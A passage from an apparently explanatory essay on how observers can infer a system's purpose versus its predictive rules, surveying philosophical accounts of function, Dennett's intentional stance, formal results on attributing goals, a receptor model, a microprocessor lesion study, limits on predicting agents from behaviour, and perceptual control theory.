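Wright's formula is too broad. In Christopher Boorse's counterexample, gas escaping from a broken hose knocks out the scientist who would have repaired it. The leak is there because it releases gas, and the gas is a consequence of the leak, but releasing gas is not the leak's function. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander excluded such cases by defining a trait's biological function as the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the past. Millikan and later Justin Garson extended the idea to things that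 arise within one lifetime, such as new concepts or antibodies. By that standard, if a program had tried several rules and kept copying because copying earned matches, its rule would have a function without a designer.

Functions can also change. The first feathers may have spread because they helped in mating displays, and lasted because they kept animals warm and later because they helped them fly. Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore defines a trait's function by fairly recent selection only. If the experimenters stopped scoring the game but kept the program running because its marks made a convenient record, the rule would have a new function even though the program was unchanged.

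The biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomy" in 1958 for the goal-directed organisation of living things. He wanted a word that didn't suggest that future events cause present ones. Jacques Monod used the idea to separate how an organism reaches its goals, which feedback mechanisms explain, from why it has those mechanisms, which natural selection explains. According to Okasha, Ernst Mayr also required a teleonomic process to have an endpoint and to follow an evolved program that encodes that endpoint. Okasha objects that genes respond too much to their surroundings to work as such a program. The matching program is certainly a program, but it raises a different problem for Mayr's definition because nothing in its code refers to a match.

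A single behaviour can have a goal that differs from its function. Wright described freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. He argued that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, since experimenters can steer them with lamps, but that the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be escape from predators but accepts the general point. A behaviour can follow one thing, such as light, and exist because of another that usually accompanies it, such as oxygen or safety.

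The best-known objection to historical accounts comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson. In 1987 he imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling, by chance, an exact physical copy of himself. He was writing about thought and meaning, but other philosophers used the example against historical theories of function. The copy's heart pumps blood just as Davidson's does, but no selection produced it, so on these theories pumping isn't its function. Similarly, random bits on a failing disk might happen to form the matching program. An observer who tested it would find the same three states and the same rule, and could never discover that it had no purpose.

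Millikan answers that she is defining a theoretical term in evolutionary biology, so everyday reactions to an imaginary case don't count against her definition. Neander gives a related answer to an objection about William Harvey, who identified the function of the heart in the seventeenth century without knowing about natural selection. She holds that the analysis should fit the concepts of the relevant scientific community. These answers may well be enough for biology, but outside it they leave an observer unable to learn a system's function from the system alone.

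Organisational accounts try to explain function without selection. They hold that a part has a function if what it does helps to maintain the system, and the system in turn maintains the part. The heart circulates the oxygen that its own cells need, so the copy's heart has a function from its first few beats. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez reply that some biological functions benefit only offspring, so the maintenance has to extend across generations, which makes function depend on history again. The matching program does nothing to keep itself running, so it would have no function of this kind unless the system included the people who keep it.

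### Purpose as a contribution to a larger system

Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that the function of a part explains what the whole system can do, not why the part is there. A part has the function of doing Z if it can do Z in the system and its doing Z is part of an adequate analysis of something the system can do. The heart's pumping helps to explain how an animal delivers oxygen to its tissues, and the chambers and valves help to explain how the heart pumps. The same kind of analysis applies to the pistons in a car engine.

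The function of the matching program's stored mark depends on which capacity the observer is analysing. If the observer wants to explain how a steady player and the computer score together, the stored mark's function is to supply the computer's next mark. If the observer wants to explain how the computer produces a record, the function is to preserve the person's last choice. When mismatches score points, the stored mark helps to explain how a player can beat the computer.

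This flexibility allows a great many functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an analysis of this kind could also explain how some part of the body contributes to disease or death. It also rules out malfunction, because a heart with a hole in it that can't circulate enough blood lacks that function. Cummins accepted both consequences. He held that an analysis is worth giving only if the parts' abilities are simpler than the capacity it explains and different in kind from it, and if the parts are organised in a fairly complex way. There is little for this sort of analysis to explain in a program with one stored mark and two steps.

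Some philosophers accept both the historical account and the contribution account because they answer different questions. A palaeontologist can often work out how a fossil jaw contributed to biting without knowing what selection favoured in the animal's ancestors. Similarly, someone who finds the matching program on an old computer can work out its part in a game even if nobody remembers why it was written.

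Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who applied cybernetics to companies and governments, offered a simpler rule, that "the purpose of a system is what it does". Taken literally, this means that against a random player the matching program's purpose is to match a third of the time, miss two-thirds of the time and use electricity. Against someone who rotates the marks, its purpose would be to miss. No result could count as a failure, because the purpose would be whatever happened.

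Beer's slogan is easier to defend as he used it, as advice about organisations. An office may promise to answer every application and still lose a third of them each year. If the people in charge know this and could correct it, the losses are better evidence than the promise of why the office keeps working this way. On this reading, the slogan comes close to Wright's question about why a practice continues. But the inference depends on somebody having been able to change the result, and an office may also lose applications because it can't afford more staff.

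### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how an observer can best predict a system, rather than what a purpose is. From the physical stance, the observer uses the system's physical state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes that each part will do what its designer or natural selection shaped it to do. Most people predict an alarm clock this way without knowing anything about its circuits. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to do, given its beliefs and desires. People often play against chess computers this way, expecting a good move even though they could not trace the program.

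To predict the matching program from the physical stance, an observer would need to know the voltages in the computer's memory. An observer taking the design stance uses the rule "copy the last mark". One taking the intentional stance supposes that the program wants to match and believes that the person will repeat. All three would predict a spade after a spade, but after a thousand misses the prediction from the intentional stance would differ from the other two. A rational agent that wanted to match would by then have stopped believing that the person repeats. The program keeps copying, so an observer can predict it from the intentional stance only by attributing to it a belief that no evidence can change.

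An obvious objection to the intentional stance is that it works on anything. Dennett raised it himself, noting that a lectern could be said to believe it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want to stay there. He replied that describing the lectern this way lets us predict nothing we didn't already know, whereas by treating a person or a chess computer as an agent we can often predict behaviour that nobody could feasibly calculate by other means.

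In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett asked whether beliefs and desires are then real or merely convenient. He counted a pattern in some data as real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item, whether or not anyone has found such a description. The noisy version of the matching program has a pattern in this sense, whatever anyone thinks of the program. For an observer who already has the person's marks, listing the computer's next 49 marks takes 49 × 1.585, or about 78 bits. Giving the rule and a list of its exceptions takes about 49 × 0.57, or 28 bits, plus the length of the rule.

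The observer can compress the marks equally well with "copies the last mark" or "wants to match and expects a repeat". Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same data, each tolerating different errors, with no further fact to decide between them. His compression test supports the existence of a pattern in the marks, but for a program this simple, it gives the observer no reason to describe that pattern in terms of purpose.

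### Beliefs and goals that fit the same behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, developed a mathematical framework inspired by Dennett's idea, though they don't present it as a full version of his theory. They start from a system's policy, which specifies how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, with probabilities where needed. A mechanistic description explains the policy by internal states and rules, while a normative-epistemic description explains it by a goal and beliefs. To give a normative-epistemic description, a theorist imagines an environment and an event in it that counts as success, then checks whether the policy maximises the chance of at least one success. If it does, the theorist may treat the system as believing that it is in that environment and trying to succeed there, even if its real environment is quite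 different.

The next table applies the framework to the most-recently-used rule. Suppose that only one round counts, that any round might be the one, and that the program never learns which. A theorist can choose among at least three attributions:

| Belief about the person | Goal | Chance of success with the copied mark | Chance with any other mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats 80% of the time and plays each other mark 10% | Match | 0.8 | 0.1 |
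| Repeats 10% of the time and plays each other mark 45% | Mismatch | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Will end all hope of success if the program ever fails to copy | Avoid that | 1 | 0 |

Copying is the best policy in every row, so all three attributions are permissible. The observer can attribute the opposite goal as long as they also attribute different beliefs. McGregor and colleagues argue more generally that an observer can't infer preferences from behaviour without knowing the beliefs, or beliefs without knowing the preferences.

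The last row generalises to any deterministic system, because a theorist can imagine an environment in which a single departure from the system's actual behaviour would make success impossible. That behaviour is then the only optimal policy. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some goal and environment if and only if it is deterministic. Being optimal for some goal therefore doesn't distinguish agents from other systems, since a clock's behaviour is also optimal for some goal.

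The noisy program copies nine times out of ten, but because it sometimes plays each of the three marks, it is optimal only in an environment where all three are equally good. A theorist would have to say that it believes the person plays at random, or that it doesn't care about the result. Within the framework, the theorist can avoid this conclusion by comparing the system only with others under the same limits. Among programs that must play every mark at least 5% of the time, copying with probability 0.9 is again the best policy when the person usually repeats.

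Even the way attributed beliefs change can depend on the goal. Suppose an agent needs only one success, and its first step has a 90% chance of bringing it. If the step succeeds, the agent enters situation X, where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, the agent enters situation Y, where only action B would bring success. The agent can't tell which situation it is in. It should do B, because A would work only in X, where it has already succeeded. It therefore acts as if it were certainly in Y, although an onlooker would put the chance of X at 90%. McGregor and colleagues call this way of updating beliefs value-laden filtering.

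Their framework provides a test for which attributions are consistent, but not yet for which are better or more natural. It also doesn't describe how a system represents its beliefs. For example, a person can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without ever thinking that the square of that number is 49, and the framework can't express the difference between the two thoughts.

### When a regulator can be interpreted as having a model

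Ashby and Roger Conant claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point out that the 1970 proof covered only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. They instead prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having a model. Their approach builds on work from 2021 in which Virgo, Biehl and McGregor interpreted a system's internal states as beliefs that change consistently with its inputs.

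The observer first chooses a good set, made up of the combinations of agent state x and environment state y that count as satisfactory. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty collection R of combinations that never leads outside itself. Once the system is in R, it stays there, so things stay satisfactory. The observer can then give the agent in state x the belief

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}

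meaning that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change as those of a careful reasoner would, except that the agent may forget things it no longer needs.

In the matching game, x is the stored mark and y is the mark the person is about to play. If the person keeps playing one mark and the observer counts matches as good, R consists of the three pairs in which x and y agree. The observer can then interpret the program with a heart in memory as believing that the person will play a heart. If the person instead plays heart, spade, diamond in rotation and the observer counts mismatches as good, R can consist of the pairs (heart, spade), (spade, diamond) and (diamond, heart). The observer can then interpret the same stored heart as the belief that the person will play a spade. R could also contain all six mismatched pairs,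 in which case the belief would be only that the next mark isn't a heart. If the person rotates the marks and the observer counts matches as good, no suitable R exists, and the program isn't a good regulator.

Some of these models are trivial. A doorstop that keeps a door open counts as a good regulator, but it has only one state, so the belief the theorem attributes to it never changes. At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues describe a detective who rules out suspects one by one, and whose changing states reflect what the detective has learned. The matching program lies between them, since its attributed belief changes with each new mark but never depends on more than one mark.

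### A fact about the system or a permissible description

Virgo and colleagues say that the observer has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and how it is doing it. To them, none of these seems to be an inherent property of the system. They don't regard the choice as arbitrary, because the regularities that make an interpretation possible are real. How often the matching program matches a given player is one such regularity, but the system doesn't determine whether a match is good.

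More generally, Okasha doubts whether goal-directed processes have anything in common. The usual examples include the growth of an embryo, a salmon's journey home and the working of an engine, and understanding one of them reveals nothing about how the others work. Psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. Perhaps people group these processes together only because each reminds them of someone pursuing a goal. Hunting *Portia* spiders have this effect because they make detours around obstacles that hide their prey, as if they had planned a route. But experiments show that they decide which way to move by whether they can see horizontal lines.

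Realists about purpose can reply that the formal results start from behaviour alone. Many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as Moore showed for finite machines, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact about which mechanism a system contains. Okasha similarly criticises Nagel for confusing what makes a process goal-directed with how people can tell that it is. If a purpose depends on a system's history or internal organisation, two systems could behave identically and have different purposes.

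Bedau gives further reasons not to make purpose depend on human interest. Goal-directed creatures presumably existed before people did, and there may be others that nobody will ever discover. And caring where a marble comes to rest does not give the marble a goal.

The realist still has to say which fact makes behaviour goal-directed. Okasha thinks the most promising candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour, for example because the system compares it with the present situation and acts to reduce the difference. He isn't sure this covers all the processes biologists have wanted to include. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, look to how a creature's habits of perceiving and acting depend on one another and on its goals. On their account, error is a breakdown in this coordination, so they can say that an infant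 or an animal has gone wrong by its own standards without appealing to evolutionary history.

The matching program has no state that represents a match and no habits that can conflict, so realists of either kind would deny that it has a goal. Its function is easier to settle, because it depends on what the designers chose the rule to do. An observer who thought the program was meant to help people avoid matches would be wrong about that, however well the description fitted its behaviour. The formal results don't contradict this claim, since they don't take the program's history into account. But they do show that an observer can't establish it from behaviour alone, even if they know every response the program would ever make.

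The accounts therefore ask an observer to recognise different things, and they give different answers for the same rule:

| Account | What the observer must recognise | Answer for the most-recently-used rule |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Signals from a goal that correct the behaviour | Matching |
| Plasticity and persistence | A result that returns from many starts and after disturbances | Matching, with a steady player; copying, with any player |
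| Benefit | Someone or something for which the result is good | Matching, when the players want matches |
| History | The effect that explains why the rule is there | Matching, because the designers chose it for that |
| Contribution | What the rule helps a larger system to do | Varies between a game, a record and a file menu |
| Beer's slogan | What the system regularly does | Whatever match rate the player's habits produce |
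| Intentional stance | Beliefs and desires that help to predict the behaviour | Matching, with a fixed belief that the person will repeat |
| Formal versions of the stance | A goal and beliefs that consistently fit the behaviour | Matching, mismatching or simply copying |

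## Having one kind of understanding without the other

The matching program follows the same copying rule whether its users want matches or mismatches. An observer can therefore know the whole rule without knowing which result the users want, and so have predictive understanding without purposive understanding.

The argument works if the purpose depends on why somebody chose the rule, on who benefits, or on the larger system. It doesn't work under Stafford Beer's slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does, because what the program does with a given player follows from the rule and the player's habits. Even then, an observer could know the rule without having worked out the match rate, much as someone can know the rules of chess without knowing who is winning.

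The argument also leaves open the possibility that the structure of a system's predictive rules usually reflects its purpose closely enough to be a good guide to it in practice. Researchers have looked for such a connection in a model molecule and a computer chip, for which they knew all the rules in advance.

### A receptor's causal states and its job

Marzen studied the Monod-Wyman-Changeux molecule, a widely used model of biological sensors. One such sensor sits where a nerve meets a muscle and responds to the concentration of acetylcholine, a chemical that signals whether the muscle fibre should contract. The molecule is either active or inactive. In the simplest version it has one site where a signalling molecule, called a ligand, can attach, so it has four states:

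| | Site empty | Ligand attached |
|---|---|---|
| Active | A0 | A1 |
| Inactive | I0 | I1 |

The molecule moves at random between neighbouring states, and each move has its own rate. Ligands attach and detach in both configurations, and attach faster when their concentration is higher. An empty molecule can switch between A0 and I0. Marzen compares a molecule that can't switch between A1 and I1 with one that does so very rarely. The observer sees only whether the molecule is active, as in most experiments on receptors of this kind.

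If a molecule can switch only when it carries no ligand, the observer learns its exact state each time it switches. For example, a molecule that has just become active must be in A0. From then on, the best prediction depends only on whether the molecule is active and how long ago it last switched. For an observer who checks at regular intervals, the statistical complexity, which is the information needed to specify the causal state, is finite.

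Now suppose that A1 and I1 can turn into each other, at any rates above zero. A molecule that has just become active is almost certainly in A0 but might be in A1. The exact chance depends on how long it had been inactive, how long it had been active before that, and so on back through the record. No run of observations ever settles the question. There are now uncountably many causal states, each with a slightly different prediction, and the statistical complexity jumps from finite to infinite. (The published version of the study, from 2018, says "very likely infinite".)

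What the molecule does for a cell barely changes at the jump. Marzen examined two functional quantities. The *binding curve* gives the proportion of time the molecule is active at each ligand concentration, and the *transfer function* describes how strongly it responds when the concentration rises and falls at different speeds. Both change smoothly as the forbidden transitions open. At a concentration of 0.01, and with the other rates that Marzen uses to illustrate the binding curve, the equations give an active proportion of 91.59% when the transitions are closed and 91.57% when both are open at a rate of 0.0001. The excess entropy, which measures how much information the past shares with the future, also barely changes, because the molecule's sequences of active and inactive periods stay almost the same.

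Marzen concludes from this that causal structure and biological function are "orthogonal" descriptions of a process, at least for the functions usually considered. If they were related, no adjustment of the rates should change one enormously while leaving the other almost unchanged, but opening the forbidden transitions does.

The argument's weakest step is the assumption that, if causal structure and function were related, receptors with similar jobs would have similar causal structure. Temperature determines whether water freezes, even though a tiny change near the freezing point can turn liquid into ice. An observer can also infer from infinite complexity that this molecule can switch while carrying a ligand. The argument therefore rules out causal structure as a dependable guide to a receptor's job, but it doesn't rule out every connection between the two.

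The discrepancy also depends on how little the observer sees. If the observer could see all four states, the smallest model that generates the behaviour would also be the smallest one that predicts it, and the discrepancy would disappear. Two functional quantities are also a small sample, and Marzen acknowledges that some other function might depend sharply on causal structure. "Functional computation" doesn't yet have a rigorous definition, so nobody can check every such function.

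Marzen suggests that excess entropy might be a better guide to function than statistical complexity. The two can move in opposite directions: slowing the switches of the empty molecule raises the complexity and lowers the excess entropy. But so far the only argument for excess entropy is that it varies smoothly, as the functional quantities do, and many quantities that have little to do with one another vary smoothly.

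Someone who has all the rates can calculate the binding curve and the transfer function as well as the causal states. The rules therefore determine how the molecule responds to a ligand, but not which of its responses matters to the cell. Measuring how complicated the rules are doesn't show that either.

### When the modeller states the goal first

Later work found a much closer link by building a standard of success into the model. In *Optimized Bacteria are Environmental Prediction Engines*, Marzen and Crutchfield (2018) modelled genetically identical bacteria in a changing environment. The bacteria carry inheritable chemical markers that can store information about past conditions. Each bacterium randomly takes one of several forms, with probabilities that depend on the markers, and each form's reproduction rate depends on the environment. The standard of success is the population's long-term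 growth rate.

Under some conditions on the reproduction rates, the markers raise the best achievable growth by exactly the information they carry about the next environment. For example, suppose the 0s and 1s printed by the two-state device stand for two sugars, each of which supports only one form of the bacterium. The last symbol carries 0.252 bits about the next one, so a population that remembers the last sugar gains an extra 0.252 doublings, or about 19%, per step.

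Marzen and Crutchfield also prove that if markers are limited, the best memory for growth consists of the causal states of the environment as the bacteria observe it. Someone who knew that they had evolved to grow as fast as possible, and knew the pattern of their surroundings, could therefore work out what the bacteria should remember.

But these are causal states of the surroundings, whereas Marzen's receptor study concerned those of the system's own output. The model also includes growth from the start. An observer given only the markers and the rules for updating them would know what the bacteria remember, but not that the memory serves growth. Marzen and Crutchfield propose an experiment in which populations evolve under partly predictable patterns of antibiotics, but their own evidence is mathematical. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) restates their result as part of a wider account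 of what measurements mean to the agents that make them.

### A microprocessor with every part in view

The single number in the receptor study may be too little to identify a function. An observer with full access to a system could experiment on its parts and might recognise their functions that way. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which made it possible to simulate the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

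Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each game with nobody playing and applied standard neuroscience methods to the recordings. Anyone running the simulation has the predictive rules for the whole chip. Engineers also know what a good functional description looks like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, often by changing the contents of small stores called registers. It then fetches the next instruction.

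To imitate brain lesions, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors:

| Result of the damage | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| Two games fail to start | 200 |
| One game fails to start | 186 |
| All three games start | 1,565 |

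A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that the chip has transistors for *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out small, general operations such as addition. Suppose *Donkey Kong* is the only game that has to carry a digit while starting up. Damage to the part that carries digits would then stop only *Donkey Kong*, although that part belongs to an adder that every game uses. The researcher could correctly predict what happens when the part fails, and even make a true causal claim, but would still be wrong about what the part does.

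The other methods also found patterns without finding what they were for. Some transistors switched more often at particular levels of screen brightness, but the ones that Jonas and Kording display had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of its computation. Another method tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict future activity in another. It correctly found that the registers influenced the accumulator, another small store, but in *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the opposite direction. A method that compressed the activity of all the transistors into six components picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. An engineer would recognise these, but they don't reveal the cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions.

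The study provides only limited evidence about whether the two kinds of understanding are independent. The functions it left unexplained were those of the chip's parts, in Robert Cummins's sense of what a part contributes to a larger system. It did not require anyone to discover the purpose of the whole chip. Jonas and Kording also conclude only that their methods were inadequate, and they think better theories and experiments could have revealed more.

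Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from processors and warn against generalising too freely. Brains are noisy, they do far more in parallel, and undamaged regions can sometimes take over from damaged ones. But Jonas and Kording argue that several of the differences ought to have made the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor where a brain has hundreds of types of neuron, it behaves the same way every time, and an experimenter can alter any part of it. They also say that a large mammalian brain has much more specialised parts than the chip, so lesions might well be more informative there.

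A fairer criticism is that starting a video game uses too much of the chip at once, and a careful neuroscientist would look for a task that isolates one operation. Jonas and Kording agree that they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had repeated the same calculation at every step. They add that if they had known about adders, they could have searched for them. An experimenter who already has some idea of the chip's functions can therefore use the same access to it much more effectively.

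Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues similarly argue in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that researchers should usually analyse a behaviour and the task it solves before they study how neurons produce it. They distinguish understanding a behaviour from knowing how to change it by interfering with neurons. They point to the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose cells and connections biologists have mapped completely but can't fully explain how these produce its behaviour. The worm is a weaker example than the chip, because a wiring diagram alone doesn't give the rules by which its cells respond. *A dynamical perspective* applies the lesson of the chip outside neuroscience, to research on how single cells regulate their genes.

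### Predicting the arrival but not the turns

Examples of understanding the purpose of a system's behaviour without knowing its rules are easier to find. A visitor to an unfamiliar city might be driven to the airport by a friend who lives there. The visitor has no idea which way the friend will go at each junction, but confidently expects to reach the airport.

If the route has ten junctions with three choices at each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of turns. A visitor who knows nothing about the roads has about one chance in 59,000 of guessing the right sequence, but can still reasonably put the chance of arriving at 95%. The visitor would make the same prediction if the friend lived on the other side of the city and took a different route.

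People can often predict an outcome without working out the steps in between, but the same knowledge would usually let them predict those steps too. If a coin starts with heads showing and turns over every minute, we can tell that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without imagining each turn. The same reasoning tells us that it will show tails after 37 minutes. The visitor, however, knows enough about the friend to predict the end of the journey but almost nothing about the middle.

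The prediction works only if the visitor is right about the friend's goal. Another driver who had the same car and knew the roads just as well, but wanted the visitor to stay, might set off in any direction.

The friend also has to be competent, which means knowing the roads well enough and being right about which airport the flight leaves from and when. This competence depends on the city as well as the driver, since the same driver might get lost elsewhere. The visitor can be confident of it without knowing any street names, because the friend has lived there for years.

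Finally, the friend must have at least one way to reach the airport. The visitor doesn't need to know which roads are open, but if a flood has cut them all, even a willing and skilful driver will fail. If the visitor is 95% sure of each of these three conditions, and together they guarantee arrival, the chance of arriving is at least 85%, whether or not the conditions are independent.

A weak chess player watching Garry Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster is much like the visitor. The onlooker can only guess that each player will make the move that looks best to the onlooker, and would guess the same move for either player in the same position. But the onlooker expects Kasparov to win. The result of the game can test this belief about his strength, even though the belief doesn't help predict any single move.

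The system doesn't have to be intelligent for this to happen. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict tomorrow's room temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The heating adjusts to the weather and the number of people in the room, which keeps the temperature steady.

A pinball machine gives good reason not to treat a predictable end and an unpredictable path as proof of a purpose. The ball's path is very hard to predict and the ball will almost certainly end up in the drain at the bottom, but nobody thinks it wants to get there. We can work out where it finishes from local tendencies alone, because the table slopes and the ball tends to move down from nearly any point. By contrast, a friend driving a visitor to the airport may have to head away from it to reach the motorway, so the visitor predicts their arrival from where the friend wants to end up.

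The visitor can still predict some of the friend's behaviour, such as that the friend will get them to the airport, but doesn't know the state space or the rules that produce the turns. Similarly, someone who knew only that the matching program was designed to match, and that it does this well with steady players, would expect a run of hearts to bring matches. They couldn't say what the program would play after heart, heart, spade, because several different rules serve the same purpose with a steady player.

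### How far a known goal carries into a new setting

The visitor relied on the friend's competence in one particular city. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can predict about a competent agent in conditions where nobody has watched it. Each result is scored from 0 to 1, and the agent chooses the decision that it expects to score highest on average. Its expectations come from an internal model of what causes what. They call the agent *grounded* in a setting if this model gives the right probabilities for what follows each decision there. The observer knows these probabilities for the original setting and knows that the agent is grounded there, but can't see the model.

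Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. Patients have blood pressure at one of two levels, here called A and B, and belong to five equally common types that nobody can observe directly:

| Type | Blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | No | Yes |
| 2 | B | No | Yes |
| 3 | B | Yes | No |
| 4 | A | Yes | Yes |
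| 5 | B | No | No |

Treatment 1 works for three types out of five and treatment 0 for two, so if the system has to give everyone the same treatment, it prefers treatment 1. Now suppose that all the patients start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at level A. Types 1 and 4 were at that level already, so the drug makes no difference to them. For the other types, the record contains no information about how either treatment works at level A. Bellot and colleagues describe two internal models that reproduce the original record exactly but disagree about the new patients:

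| Internal model | Expected success of treatment 0 | Expected success of treatment 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.8 | Treatment 1 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.4 | Treatment 0 |

The observer knows the goal and knows that the system was competent, but still can't predict the choice. The record only narrows the possibilities. Treatment 1 works for both types that were already at level A, which make up 40% of patients, and might work for none, some or all of the remaining 60%. The system must therefore assign it a probability of success between 0.4 and 1. The same reasoning gives treatment 0 a range from 0.2 to 0.8. The expected advantage of treatment 1 is then between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Since it could be negative or positive, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

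In general, when the agent has no other information about the patient, an observer can rule out decision b if some other decision a satisfies

P(success and level A, given a) − P(success and level A, given b) − P(level B, given b) > 0

Bellot and colleagues prove that this condition is exact, meaning that if it fails for every pair of decisions, there are always models that fit the record but lead to opposite choices. Familiarity matters because of the condition's last term. If the treatments had worked just as well among patients at level A, but those patients had made up more than two-thirds of the original group, the observer could have ruled out treatment 0.

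They also vary what the observer knows. The next table gives the lowest expected advantage that each treatment could have over the other. To rule out a treatment, the observer would need a number above zero:

| What the observer knows | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The drug fixes blood pressure, and the system's original beliefs were exact | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but its original probabilities could be off by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
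| The same as the first row, but it pursues a substitute goal, met in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Level A becomes more common (90% of patients), for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure changes, but not how | −1 | −1 |

The fourth row applies to patients at level A. Its numbers are cautious estimates, so the real limits could be less severe. In the last row, the range is as wide as possible, and Bellot and colleagues prove that this is true whatever the original record contains. The observer also learns nothing about new choices if the system's real goal could be unrelated to the one in the record. Such an observer might be like someone who thinks a robot wants less blue in the world, when it only fires at whatever looks blue. But watching an agent succeed in several settings narrows the range.

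Behaviour can also leave part of the agent's purpose unknown. Bellot and colleagues consider whether a system intends to be fair, meaning that under its own model, belonging to a different group wouldn't change anyone's expected result. Any record of behaviour is consistent with perfect fairness, so an observer can never establish from it that a system doesn't intend to be fair. The observer also can't establish that the system is even close to fair, because the range of possible unfairness is always a full point wide on the scale of results.

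The airport prediction still holds because it was about the result and assumed competence in the setting where the drive took place. A similar prediction is possible in the medical example if the observer also assumes competence there. Suppose one of the two internal models is true of the new patients, and the system has that one. It will choose treatment 1 if the first model is true and treatment 0 if the second is, and will succeed 80% of the time in either case. The observer can predict the success rate but not the treatment. If the system has the wrong model, it succeeds only 20% or 40% of the time, and the observer can't tell this in advance from knowing its goal.

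These are worst-case limits. They count every model that fits the record equally, including very contrived ones. An observer who had good reason to think some models more likely than others, or who could look inside the system, could do better. Bellot and colleagues proved theorems and gave a worked example, but they did not test how often real AI systems approach the limits.

### Evidence without entailment

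Someone can understand a system's predictive rules without understanding the purpose of its behaviour, or the reverse. For most systems that people design, however, learning one gives some evidence about the other.

If learning a system's rule makes a particular purpose more probable, then learning that purpose makes the rule more probable. This follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising probabilities. Suppose an observer thinks the matching program's designers were equally likely to want matches or mismatches, and that they would choose the copying rule 60% of the time if they wanted matches but only 10% of the time if they wanted mismatches. The observer should then put the probability of a copying rule at 35%. Finding that the program copies raises the probability that it is meant to match from 50% to about 86%. Learning instead that it is meant to match raises the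 probability of copying from 35% to 60%.

The strength of the evidence depends on how well the designers choose rules that serve their purpose. If they picked rules without regard to what they wanted, copying would be equally likely under either purpose, and an observer who found it would learn nothing about which purpose they had. The same problem arises with natural selection. A biologist who assumes that bacteria remember whatever helps them grow could be right about a population that has lived in the same conditions for thousands of generations, but wrong about one that has just moved, because its markers may still follow the pattern of the old environment.

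## Testing for a purpose by disturbing the system

Someone who watches a heating system will notice that it tends to run in cold weather. If they open a window and the room barely cools while the heating runs for longer, they can also infer that something is probably keeping the temperature steady. William Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, turned this kind of test into a general method for finding out what a person, animal or machine is controlling. In Powers's approach, now called perceptual control theory, living things act to keep what they sense at preferred values, which are their purposes.

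### The test for the controlled variable

The observer first guesses which variable the system keeps steady, such as the room's temperature. They then disturb it, for example by opening a window, and work out how much it would change if nothing opposed the disturbance. If it changes about that much, the guess was probably wrong and the observer tries another. If it changes much less, the observer checks that the system's own output opposes the disturbance. They also check that the system has to sense the variable to do this, perhaps by wrapping the thermostat in insulation. A variable that passes all these checks is a *controlled variable*.

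In the simplest case, the variable q is the sum of the system's output o and a disturbance d:

q = o + d

The system compares q with a preferred value r, called the reference, and responds in proportion to the difference:

o = G(r − q)

The gain, G, is the strength of the response. Putting the second equation into the first gives q = G(r − q) + d, and therefore

q = (Gr + d)/(1 + G)

Suppose G is 50, r is 0 and d is 10. If the system did nothing, q would be 10. With control, q is 10/51, or about 0.2, and o is about −9.8, so the system has cancelled 98% of the disturbance. If r were 5, q would settle at about 5.1, so an observer can estimate the reference from where the variable comes to rest. (The equations describe the system once it has settled. A real system with a high gain has to change its output gradually, or it will overshoot and oscillate.)

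### The behavioural illusion

An observer who never thought of q might record only the disturbance and the output. When r is 0, the equations give

o = −Gd/(1 + G) = −0.98d

This straight line predicts the output for any value of d. The observer has an accurate predictive rule but doesn't know that the system is keeping q near zero.

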